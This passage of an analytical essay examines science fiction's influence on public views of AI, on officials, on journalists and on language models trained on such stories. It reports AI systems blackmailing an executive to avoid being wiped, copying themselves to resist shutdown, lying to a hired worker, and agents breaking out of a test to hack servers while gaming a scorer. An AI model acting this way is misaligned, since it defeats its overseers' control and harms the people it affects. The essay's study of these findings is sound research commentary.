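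Respondents also judged individual films, including *I, Robot* and *2001*, in which machines kill for a supposedly higher purpose. Fifty-one per cent considered the AI in *I, Robot* realistic, compared with 44 per cent for *2001* and 35 per cent for the *Terminator* films. About 45 per cent described the portrayal of AI in *I, Robot* as a mix of positive and negative, and about as many said the same of *2001*. That is understandable for *I, Robot*, which has Sonny as well as VIKI. It is more surprising for *2001*, in which HAL, the only prominent AI, kills most of the crew, though many viewers pity HAL.

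For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal presented a nationally representative British sample with eight common narratives about AI, four optimistic and four pessimistic. They also asked respondents what AI is, how likely it was to affect them in their lifetimes, and whether they could influence it. The narratives about automation were the best known, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans.

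People can know a narrative without believing it. According to *Scary Robots*, 42 per cent of respondents gave a plausible definition of AI, while 25 per cent thought it meant robots. That association may come from films, but it may also come from reports about car factories, and researchers cannot tell from people's reaction to a narrative where they first encountered it.

In March 2020, an online survey asked 1,900 adults from a nationally representative American panel how often they watched science fiction and what they thought of AI. According to the University of Delaware, which described the survey that August, 67 per cent of frequent science fiction viewers thought that people should do more to develop AI, compared with 55 per cent of non-viewers. Frequent viewers were also more likely to say that AI would do society more good than harm. Paul Brewer, one of the researchers, found this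 fascinating because science fiction films so often portray AI negatively.

*Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence*, the report on the survey, records that more than half of Americans worried that AI might eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Yet even among non-viewers, 55 per cent wanted more AI development, so some people must have held both opinions or come close to it.

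Later surveys also link watching science fiction to support for AI. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) found this for AI in general in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. In *The Future of Farming*, Bingaman and Tellesen (2025) found that Californians who watched a lot of science fiction were more supportive of AI in agriculture. People who followed technology news closely were also more supportive, which suggests that an interest in technology may explain both habits.

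### The "killer robots" experiment

The closest thing to an experiment on how these characters affect the public comes from research on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners who want a treaty to ban these weapons call them "killer robots", and the weapons' supporters accuse the campaigners of using films to scare the public.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in a 2018 journal article, which they summarise in Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and television series, several of which featured killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer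 robots" changed people's attitudes.

Neither the label nor the order of the questions made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. Carpenter had found in an earlier survey that support for a ban stayed the same whether or not the campaign's name included the words "killer robots". But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and opposition was stronger still among the most devoted fans, and only among them, if they had answered the film questions first.

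Young and Carpenter randomized only the order of the questions, not people's exposure to science fiction. Their experiment therefore supports the claim that a reminder of the films strengthened fans' opposition, but the general difference between fans and others is a correlation, like the one in the Delaware survey.

That claim depends on a small group. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 respondents were devoted fans, 50 in each half, with opinion among them about evenly divided. A reminder would have had to move their opinion by about 28 percentage points for the experiment to have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. A smaller real effect would usually be missed, and if it did reach statistical significance, the estimate would probably be too large by chance. The experiment needs repeating with many more fans.

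Sample size also limits what the result for everybody else can show. With 500 people in each half, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 9 points, so a large effect is unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed one of 3 or 4 points. Seeing a list of titles is also a weak substitute for watching a film. Both halves of the sample had grown up in a country where nearly everyone has heard of the Terminator, so the experiment could test only the effect of mentioning such films again.

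When Young and Carpenter asked respondents to explain their answers in their own words, they gave moral, philosophical and tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction. Young and Carpenter infer that people fear the weapons themselves. This is probably true of many respondents, since people can dislike the idea of a machine deciding whom to shoot without having seen it in a film. But people can also absorb an idea from fiction without thinking of fiction as their reason for holding it.

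Other kinds of wording do change opinions. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Michael Horowitz reports that support for autonomous weapons rises when a survey presents them as more necessary. Carpenter, who criticised his study in a post on the same site, objected that its scenarios all favoured the weapons, and said he would have been the first to complain if she had primed people with weapons that went haywire or turned on their masters. Such a survey would be a biased measure of what the public already thinks, but it would have been a very useful test of how fiction affects opinion, because those scenarios are the plots of the films.

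More recent experiments have not filled this gap. In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,035 Americans and varied which tweets about AI image generators they saw, with some presenting the output as real art and others describing artists' concerns or outrage. The Delaware researchers had earlier tested scary and gentle images of AI, and concluded that messages about the technology shape people's opinions of it. But people absorb a tweet or a picture in seconds, without the plot of a film or the two hours they might spend growing fond of it.

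### The imagination gap

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) distinguish expectation from imagination, which surveys often conflate. Expectation is what people think is likely, and imagination is what they can picture, whether or not they think it will happen. Their main finding is an "AI futures imagination gap", in which people describe bad futures with AI vividly and easily but struggle to describe good ones.

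Researchers interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 in Budapest, 30 before ChatGPT's release, between October 2021 and April 2022, and 30 after it, between October 2024 and February 2025. They excluded students of science and technology and anyone who worked in IT. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction. In interviews lasting half an hour to an hour, the students were asked to imagine a very good and a very bad future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately to say what they really expected.

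The students readily described bad futures. One described cities in flames, a civil war between humans and robots, and then a robot dictatorship, and added that this was probably from a film whose title he couldn't remember. About a third of the students sometimes gave a title instead of a description, and one answered the question about a bad future with just "Like the Matrix!" Many of the students thought first of *The Terminator*.

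The students' descriptions of good futures were shorter and vaguer. One student said that healthcare and education would be much better and every country safer. The only science fiction the students mentioned in this part of the interview was *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. *Elysium* is a strange model for a good future, since its advanced medical machines are on a space station reserved for the rich. Vicsek and Pinter note that some students borrowed from the pleasant opening scenes of films, before anything goes wrong.

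Most of the good futures were about making daily life easier. Robots would cook, clean and wash the dishes, and people would run their homes by voice. These futures were much like the present, while in the bad ones the whole of society had changed radically.

Some of the students' hopes and fears were alike. One hoped for an almost idyllic life with robots who "are there to serve and help us", which is nearly what Williamson's humanoids promised in their shop window. Another feared a future like the film *WALL-E*, in which robots do everything and people are no longer useful. Underhill's daughter gave up the violin in such a world. The two students may have been picturing much the same household. In the answers that the researchers quote, neither mentions whether the people could send the robots away.

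Vicsek and Pinter connect the gap with science fiction for several reasons. Fifty of the 60 students mentioned the genre without prompting, and they drew on it far more to describe bad futures than good ones. More than half said the bad future was easier to talk about, generally explaining that they had seen more portrayals of it. Only eight students thought science fiction had not influenced them, and seven of these had brought it up themselves during the interview. Surveys like the one by Santos and colleagues may therefore miss some of the films' influence, because people who report none may still use the films in their thinking.

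The influence also seems to reach people who avoid the films. They pick up the plots from friends, jokes and the internet. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

The interviews are convincing evidence that films supply many of the words and images people use for a bad future, but weaker evidence that films are why people describe bad futures more easily than good ones. Disasters may be easier to describe anyway, because a story needs only one thing to go badly wrong, whereas a good society needs many things to go right at once and people disagree about what those things are. Films also don't explain why far more readers know Dante's hell than his heaven.

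To help decide between these explanations, researchers could ask the same students to describe the best and worst futures of something that has inspired fewer blockbusters, such as housing. If the good future of housing were just as hard to describe, the gap would have little to do with films about robots. Vicsek and Pinter do not report whether the 15 students who liked science fiction had a wider gap than the other 45, so researchers could check that too. But a similar gap in both groups would be hard to interpret, because the theory is that the plots reach everybody.

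The size of the gap is also uncertain. The researchers sensibly compared what students said they found easy with how fully they described each future, and suspected that some who found the good future easier were being hopeful. But they give no word counts or vividness scores. They also acknowledge that 60 students in one city cannot represent the public, though the students mentioned the same Western films that people watch in much of the world.

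The students expected a much calmer future than the ones they imagined. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. The rest typically thought it had some truth but was greatly exaggerated for the plot. They tended to put the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away and considered household help far more likely. A few became more positive about AI because the films seemed so unfair to it.

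Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like science fiction. A person who hears that an AI system might resist being switched off may think of HAL and stop listening, although the argument for that concern does not depend on the film.

The second group of students relied less on films. Many had used ChatGPT or image generators, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some thought that a fluent chatbot made the old stories more plausible, while others found the stories exaggerated after using one. The two groups were made up of different students, which could explain part of the change, but people also plausibly rely less on films about a technology once they use it every week.

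The researchers think the gap matters politically because people who cannot picture a good future will find it hard to argue for one. Chubb, Reed and Cowling call for more realistic stories in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2024), in which experts complain that popular stories distract the public from what AI can do now. Vicsek and Pinter want more ambitious stories about good societies. They recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a desirable future and works backwards to the steps that would lead there.

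This political argument is plausible, but the interviews did not test whether students with a richer picture of the future were more likely to vote, protest or join a public debate. Detailed utopias also exist already, such as the one in Banks's Culture novels, but the students' few examples of good futures all came from the screen.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. The students in Budapest said what they could imagine and, separately, what they expected. The Delaware respondents said whether they approved of developing AI, and Young and Carpenter's respondents gave their opinion of one military use of it. A single person could picture a robot uprising in detail, consider it unlikely, want more AI in hospitals and oppose robot soldiers, and would therefore appear to be influenced by science fiction in one study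 and enthusiastic about AI in another.

People also choose what they watch. Suppose 400 people in a town of 1,000 are keen on technology, and they are more likely than the others both to watch science fiction and to favour AI. In the following example, the films have no effect on anybody.

| | Favour AI among frequent viewers | Favour AI among others |
|---|---|---|
| Keen on technology | 176 of 220 (80%) | 144 of 180 (80%) |
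| Not keen | 54 of 120 (45%) | 216 of 480 (45%) |
| Whole town | 230 of 340 (68%) | 360 of 660 (55%) |

Viewers and non-viewers who are equally keen on technology have the same opinion. In the town as a whole, viewers are 13 points more favourable, almost exactly the gap in the Delaware survey, because more of them like technology. The films could even be frightening people. If watching them lowered viewers' support by 5 points, viewers would still be about 8 points ahead of non-viewers.

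The Delaware figures are weak evidence that something like this is happening. Sixty-three per cent of people who used voice assistants such as Siri favoured developing AI, compared with 51 per cent of those who did not. The same 12-point gap separated frequent viewers from non-viewers. Using Siri may well make people like AI, but people who like new technology are also more likely to use Siri. Researchers can adjust for age, education and similar differences, but they can seldom measure everything that leads a person to choose a film like *Colossus*.

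The effects of these stories are also hard to measure because they may change over time. Young and Carpenter looked for the effect of a reminder within a single survey, whereas the students in Budapest were drawing on plots they had picked up over many years. A film could alarm people briefly and have no effect by the following month, or it could do little at first and gradually become the standard example people use, long after they have forgotten where they got it. Researchers cannot distinguish these effects with a survey on a single day. They would also struggle to find people who don't know the stories to compare with those who do.

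"Science fiction" is also a broad category. A person who watches it every night may be watching Skynet destroy cities or R2-D2 repair a spaceship. If the two kinds of story have opposite effects, a survey that counts hours of viewing will show little or no overall effect, even if both effects are strong.

Most surveys that compare viewers with non-viewers date from 2020 or soon after, before most people had talked to a chatbot, so their figures may no longer hold. Familiarity has not obviously reassured the public. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, a 2025 paper on American opinion, found no improvement in views of AI science between 2024 and 2025, although more Americans had taken up AI applications since ChatGPT's release. People were most concerned about unintended consequences. The paper notes that this fits the media's growing attention to the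 dangers of AI, but leaves the question of whether media exposure is a cause to future studies.

### Machines that override people

None of these studies tests whether fiction leads people to expect that AI will override their refusal. The Texas survey's item about taking over the world comes close, but it concerns what AI can do rather than what it will do. Somebody who ticked it might have been thinking of a machine that hates people, a dictator using AI as a weapon, or a well-meaning guardian like VIKI. The British narrative about AI becoming more powerful than humans also doesn't specify what the AI would do with its power. The Budapest students came closer by describing machine dictatorships in their own words, but they described them only as things they could imagine.

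The studies do not compare cold machines with caring ones. Nader and colleagues showed their focus groups clips of HAL and Ultron, then of WALL-E and R2-D2, and asked what services a good AI could provide. They used the clips to start a discussion and did not measure whether the clips changed anyone's expectations. Their "good" robots were also mostly helpers that do not rule anyone. A machine like Mother, who is patient and affectionate but has killed nearly everyone, would have been harder to classify.

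Stories about cold machines and stories about friendly ones could teach people different lessons. People who have mostly seen cold machines may learn to watch for a flat voice and a red light. They might then trust a friendly system too readily, even though CelestAI and the humanoids, which are friendlier than HAL, take more from people than he does. People who have seen *M3GAN* may be more suspicious of a machine that says it cares.

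A researcher could test whether these films change expectations by randomly assigning people to watch *Colossus*, *I Am Mother* or a film with no AI in it. The next day, and again three months later, everyone would read about an AI system that is certain a patient is wrong to refuse treatment, and say whether they expected the system to accept the refusal. If the films' effect were as small as the difference over world domination in the Texas survey, roughly 19 per cent against 24, the researcher would need more than 1,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

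## How researchers, journalists and officials use the characters

Journalists often illustrate articles about AI with the Terminator, the humanoid killer that Skynet sends back in time. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 Royal Society report, calls it the image of choice for many British news outlets when they discuss AI safety. American generals have referred to the Terminator when talking about weapons, and computer scientists mention fictional robots in their papers. People who study AI disagree about whether these comparisons help people understand real machines.

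### The picture above the article

Emilia Javorsky directs the Futures program at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about AI, nuclear weapons and other threats. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she recalls that when the institute first talked about the risks of AI, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". She says people imagine a powerful AI as a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", although real systems are not malevolent.

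The institute is willing to frighten people, and in 2017 it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones assassinate their targets. But the Terminator suggests the wrong danger. It is a soldier with a body and a gun, and in the films it only carries out Skynet's decisions. A reader who sees a metal skull above an article about badly chosen objectives may conclude that the experts are worried about robots that hate people.

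According to the Royal Society, news outlets that are short of time and money keep choosing familiar, sensational pictures of humanlike machines from a stock set. It adds that films need physical characters to show on screen, and that people tend to picture any intelligent being as human because they consider humans the most intelligent animals. A photograph of Skynet itself would be dull because it would look like a room full of computers.

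### "Skynet Day"

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach first, and *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* (Moon, 2026) later reported who was responsible.

Some of the coverage invoked both Skynet and HAL. One example is WTOP News' *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026), an Associated Press story that Fortune also published, crediting Kellman and Bahr (2026). It describes "Skynet Day" as the new shorthand for 22 July and compares the news to the scene in which HAL reads the astronauts' lips. It then reassures readers that the Skynet of the films is not imminent.

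Other journalists also made the comparison and then took most of it back. *OpenAI agent's startling cyberhack* (The Irish Times, 2026) complains that comparisons with the *Terminator* films have swamped everyone in recent years, then concedes that this incident was not Arnold Schwarzenegger in a leather jacket with a shotgun. *Ever-smarter AI 'breaks out' in test* (Gulf News) retells the film's plot, admits that today's AI isn't Skynet, and concludes that the apocalypse is arriving through software updates and security patches. Three articles are too few to show how common the comparison was, but in these three the film draws attention to an event that consisted mostly of stolen passwords and software flaws.

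The comparison fits only part of what happened. The research group METR investigated the attack, and "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. This resembles Wiener's learning machine, which pursues a score instead of the purpose behind it, more than it resembles HAL or Skynet protecting itself. METR also found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in, and that the agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, whereas HAL and Skynet are single minds. But the Associated Press story, published a month before METR's findings, was right about the main point, that the system had acted in a way its makers did not anticipate.

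### The Terminator conundrum

American defence officials use the same films to explain the stakes of military AI. Reynolds (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls such references "rhetorical repertoires". In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum" and wondered what would happen when a machine could kill and nobody knew what was in its mind. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that decide faster, even if badly.

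Selva's question is mostly a reason for caution, while Work's is a reason to hurry, because no country wants its rivals to have Terminators when it has none. Reynolds worries about Work's use of the Terminator, which encourages people to believe that faster development will make them safer. Work also changes the story by giving the Terminators to the other side. In the films, Skynet is an American system that turns on Americans, and his version leaves out the danger that a country's own machines will turn on it.

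Reynolds also argues that talk of Terminators hides the more ordinary ways in which armed forces already use AI. The Pentagon's Project Maven and software from Palantir, a defence technology company, can both affect who dies. Maven helps to process and analyse data, and Palantir says its software informs decisions about targets in Ukraine.

An Israeli system called Lavender gives people a score from 0 to 100 for how likely they are to be militants, according to an intelligence officer quoted by WTOP News. The Israeli military says that analysts examine proposed targets independently. A Reddit user wrote that Skynet had arrived under a pleasant name, and he had reason to be disturbed. But Skynet takes people out of the decision altogether, so the films don't help answer the main question about Lavender, which is how carefully people check the computer's scores.

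Reynolds's evidence shows how officials talk, but it is weaker evidence that the films affect what they decide. Work's fear of a faster enemy would make sense even if he had never seen the films, and governments had the same fear about missiles in the 1960s. Some officials also use "science fiction" to mean something people don't yet believe in. Lieutenant General John Shanahan, for example, told Congress that people had to believe military AI was "real and not just science fiction". Reynolds doesn't want officials to give up fiction entirely, because invented scenarios can help analysts escape fixed ways of thinking.

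### Robots in computing papers

Computer scientists seem to mention the characters rarely, and mostly without alarm. In *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature*, Mubin, Wadibhasme and colleagues (2019) searched the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library for 18 film and television robots, taken from Carnegie Mellon University's Robot Hall of Fame and a list on IMDB. They found 121 relevant mentions in 102 publications between 1973 and 2017, or fewer than three a year. Most mentions were neutral or utopian, and philosophical papers named the robots more often than technical ones did.

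*Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) examines how papers from CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, refer to and use science fiction. Its search found 83 papers, 31 of them false positives. Of the remaining 52, 16 dealt with design theory and only 10 with robots or AI. One of the quoted references to *The Terminator* concerns devices that people insert into their bodies rather than a machine that disobeys.

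Counting names is a crude way to measure influence. A scientist who chose her career because of HAL would have no reason to mention him in a paper on speech recognition, and a passing joke counts as much as a page of argument. Both counts also stop in 2017, before chatbots made HAL a natural comparison for a published system. Still, the counts are some evidence against the idea that computer scientists routinely describe their work in terms of killer robots.

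### Whether the characters mislead

The Royal Society report makes the broadest case that fictional machines distort debate about AI. It draws on four workshops that the society and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence held in 2017 and 2018 for more than 150 scientists, scholars, journalists and others. Participants thought that popular stories concentrated on humanoid machines and on extremes of hope and fear. False fears could distract the public from existing problems that are harder to dramatise, such as biased decisions, lost privacy and unreliable digital infrastructure. They could also lead governments to regulate the wrong things and people to reject useful technology.

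In an interview for *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* (Stone, 2025), the computational linguist Emily Bender says she worries about privacy, the environmental impact of data centres and chatbots that encourage suicide, not about algorithms that become conscious and kill everyone.

The claim about distraction is plausible, but the workshops did not measure it. Fear of Skynet may distract people from present harms, or it may lead people to them, as the Associated Press story did by moving from *The Terminator* to Lavender. Researchers could compare articles that carry a Terminator picture with similar ones that don't, and count how often each group discusses bias or privacy.

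Amanda Gefter's essay in Quanta Magazine describes a different problem, the retelling of real experiments as horror stories. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that the language model GPT-4, unable to solve a visual puzzle designed to keep out machines, hired a human worker and lied to him about having poor eyesight. Gefter read the transcripts and found that the researchers had told the model to hire somebody, given it an account, a false name and a credit card, and reminded it of its task when it lost track. The model did make up the lie about its eyesight, but Harari's version, like OpenAI's own published account, leaves out the researchers' role and makes the model sound like a much more independent schemer.

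Gefter also challenged Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner who takes the loss of control over AI seriously. Hinton had told an audience in London that a chatbot copied itself to another server because it didn't want people to shut it down. Gefter traces the story to a test in which researchers had told the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs and treat nothing else as important. Hinton replied with a version of the off-switch argument, saying that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it.

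Gefter reports two objections to this. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, says that a person sent to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't start by gathering all the world's resources and making sure nobody can stop him. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, says that only something like a living body, which has to keep itself going, could care about survival. Such a thing would put survival ahead of its owner's errands, so survival could never be a subgoal.

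Mitchell's example works because the person fetching coffee wants many other things, including not to annoy his friends. The researchers in Gefter's example had told the chatbot to disregard everything except its goal, so their test is poor evidence that chatbots want to live. But it is relevant to the older worry about a machine with one badly chosen goal. Di Paolo may be right about caring, but the off-switch argument doesn't depend on it.

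Gefter concludes that there is no reason to fear that AI systems will trick or destroy people to avoid being shut down, "Unless, of course, we tell them to." That exception is large, because the owners in Wiener's old tales also got into trouble by telling something powerful what to do. Three months after her essay appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. The break-in makes it harder to trust that a system will do only what people ask, though it does not show that the agents wanted to survive.

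Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, defended the worry in Stone's article, which came out before Gefter's. He argues that an AI could be dangerous without being self-aware, since a terrorist could use one trained in virology to create a pandemic. He also cites experiments in which models used blackmail to avoid being turned off. He accepts that these don't prove an AI will one day try to wipe out humanity, but thinks it would be foolish to ignore them. His argument is based only on behaviour, so it would apply equally to HAL if HAL had no feelings.

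An article on the website Human Progress uses HAL to argue that people who fear machines will resist shutdown think of them too much like animals that evolved to survive, and that properly designed systems have goals that people control from outside. This argument depends almost entirely on the systems being properly designed, which HAL's makers believed HAL was.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks people who fear AI are describing startups and corporations that pursue growth regardless of the harm. He may well be right that their picture of AI comes from such companies. But some companies do great damage in pursuit of a narrow goal, so the comparison does not prove that a machine could not do the same.

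The characters can be useful even if they are inaccurate. Some participants in the Royal Society's workshops thought that fear of nuclear power had been partly useful because it encouraged people working on it to take safety seriously. The society also suggests that researchers use famous stories to start a conversation and then explain what is implausible about them. People who would never read a technical paper may listen to a brief discussion of HAL.

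Some characters introduce the problem of a capable system with the wrong goal better than others. The Terminator is a poor choice because the films never make clear what Skynet's goal was. Colossus is much better, but few newspaper readers would recognise it. HAL is a reasonable compromise, since almost everybody knows him and he has no body to distract readers, provided the writer also explains what the real machine had been told to do.

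### Asking for different stories

Several organisations have tried to widen the range of characters used to discuss AI. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), a press release for its report, contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a pudgy robot cat from Japanese fiction, and calls for more varied portrayals to secure public confidence in AI's potential. That is a dubious purpose for fiction, because a story written to secure confidence in a product is close to an advertisement. The report is more careful and says that controlling public narratives is neither achievable nor desirable. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence has continued the research as the Global AI Narratives project.

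The Future of Life Institute pays for new stories through contests, and Scientific American describes two of them. In the Worldbuilding Competition, teams invent futures with friendly AI. The institute runs the other, the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, with Hollywood, Health & Society and other organisations. In the script that won the first Blue Sky contest, AI serves everyone in a town equally until a rare murder unsettles them. The murder gives the story a conflict. The Royal Society's experts had also found that a world in which nothing goes wrong makes a dull story.

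Some of the friendly futures share the problems in the older fiction. One team imagined a central AI that distributes goods fairly, which is close to what Asimov's Machines did, and another imagined artificial governance programs that argue for peace. Whether these are good futures depends partly on whether the people in them can refuse the system.

The article includes no data on whether either contest changed anyone's mind. It cites the University of Texas survey for its claim that entertainment strongly shapes opinions of AI, but the survey gives that claim little support. It also cites an MIT Media Lab study in which people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative had more hostile exchanges with it. This suggests that expectations affect how a conversation goes, but it doesn't show that a hopeful television script would change those expectations. Researchers who write stories to train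 language models can measure their stories' effect more easily, because they can test the same model before and after training.

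## Do the stories change the AI systems trained on them?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, including screenplays, plot summaries, newspaper articles about killer robots and research papers warning that AI systems may deceive their makers. Post-training then teaches the model to answer as a helpful assistant. When somebody tells the finished model that it is an AI and puts it in a tense situation, it has to produce what an AI would plausibly do next, and much of what it has learned about AI characters involves them harming or deceiving people.

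The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis is that text describing AI systems as dangerous makes models trained on it behave more dangerously. Accurate text prediction could produce this effect without any malice. Given a scene in which two astronauts discuss disconnecting a computer that can read their lips, a model that is good at predicting text will continue the scene with the computer trying to stop them.

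Experiments published in 2026 support the hypothesis for small models answering simple questions. The evidence from larger models is mixed, and nobody has shown that science fiction affects models more than other writing about AI does.

### One small model, six kinds of reading

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained several versions of a small model with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Every version learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but the text about AI differed. One version got ordinary web text, and another got text with most documents about AI filtered out. For the rest, the researchers added invented documents in which an AI faced a difficult decision and behaved either badly or well. These made up about 1 per cent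 of the text when added throughout training.

Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model, wrote the 4,174 questions used to measure misbehaviour, basing them on blog posts, podcasts and textbook chapters about AI safety. Each question offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from the evaluators. The misaligned action always offers something useful to a machine pursuing a goal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

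The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 bad and 2,800 good examples for each. The researchers wrote none for the other 1,503 so they could test whether the effect carried over to new situations. The table shows the share of questions on which each version chose the misaligned action. The last column is for models that had been through post-training and were given instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless.

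| Text about AI | Main questions | Held-out questions | Main questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Bad examples added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good examples added only at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, and adding a small number at the end of training worked about as well as adding ten times as many throughout. Filtering helped less. Adding bad examples throughout training made the model slightly worse on the main questions but no worse on the held-out ones.

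A model that answered at random would score 50 per cent, and so would one that always picked the first option, because the researchers asked every question with the options in both orders. The version trained on ordinary web text showed the strongest bias towards one position, so its 45 per cent may reflect confusion as much as anything it had learned about AI. Confusion can't explain the 74 per cent for the version given bad examples late in training, so text about misbehaving AI can clearly push a small model towards the wrong answers on this test.

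After post-training, the model given bad examples throughout scored 21 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary web text (lower is better). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Bad examples at the end had the opposite effect, and post-training did not fully undo it.

Science fiction is scattered throughout pretraining, so it resembles the bad examples added throughout more than those added late. The result therefore weakens the case for blaming old films. But the researchers trained each version only once, so some of the gaps between versions could be due to chance.

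### How much of this was fiction

The filter deleted any document that mentioned HAL 9000, Skynet or 30 other fictional machines. It also deleted any that mentioned OpenAI or large language models, or that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". It flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text. The deleted documents included a report of a university discussion about military AI and a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a course on networking. The improvement from 45 to 31 per cent might therefore be due to removing novels, news or research papers.

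The added documents were just as mixed, and included lectures, news articles and textbook chapters as well as science fiction passages and film plots. Tice and colleagues tested fiction by itself in two further experiments with good examples. They used 5,219 texts that added a kindly AI to an out-of-copyright story, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being known only by an invented symbol. Both sets worked far less well than the targeted documents.

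The researchers offer several explanations. Much of the stories' text is scenery and plot, while the targeted documents are almost entirely about what the AI decides and why. The targeted documents also resemble the test. And a model this small may be unable to apply the example of Huck's loyal companion to a question about deceiving evaluators. The invented being had some influence, since the model chose better when the researchers told it that it was that being. However, they compared its score with that of the model trained on unfiltered text. The story-trained model's text had been filtered, and filtering alone lowers the score.

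### The blackmail test

The best-known case of a model acting like a film villain comes from *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In one simulation, an AI that handles email at a fictional company learns that the company is about to wipe it and that the man in charge of the wipe is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him unless he cancelled it. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of runs, and models from other companies did it too.

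The company has decided that it no longer wants the AI, and the AI tries to override that decision through blackmail. Its instructions had given it the goal of serving American interests. One model reasoned that "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability", which is the off-switch argument applied in an office email setting.

Every person and company in the test was invented, and Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use. The model misbehaved less when it wrote that it was in a test than when it wrote that the situation was real.

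A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations, while in the blackmail test the model acts by itself with tools such as email. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model treats its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned about AI characters in pretraining.

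Their evidence includes a different simulation, in which the AI had a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had attached good conduct to a character called Claude, though the model still misbehaved quite often under that name. The result doesn't show where the model's idea of the other characters came from.

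### Stories about well-behaved machines

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change the model's expectations with fiction. They had a model write 14 million tokens of stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. They trained one model on these stories and then briefly on ordinary conversations, and another on the conversations alone. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail or the other situations in the tests. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less, though the post shows the size of this effect only in a chart.

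In a larger experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65 per cent to 19 per cent after training on text that included both stories and many documents that discuss the constitution directly. The drop is often attributed to the stories, but the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

A third experiment comes closer to separating them. The researchers added about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to their existing documents. Misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, so a model that had blackmailed in 30 per cent of runs would now do so in 10 to 23 per cent. Many of the stories show AI characters in ordinary difficult conversations, setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism and staying calm, while the narrator describes their thoughts. Kutasov and colleagues believe the emphasis on psychological health matters, but concede that any stories about kind and ethical AI might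 have the same effect.

Even this experiment doesn't establish that fiction has a special effect. The model trained on the stories also had 30 million more tokens of training, and the researchers don't report the effect of the same quantity of extra essays. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) substantially reduced the same kind of misbehaviour with a different kind of writing, documents that discuss a developer's written rules for its model.

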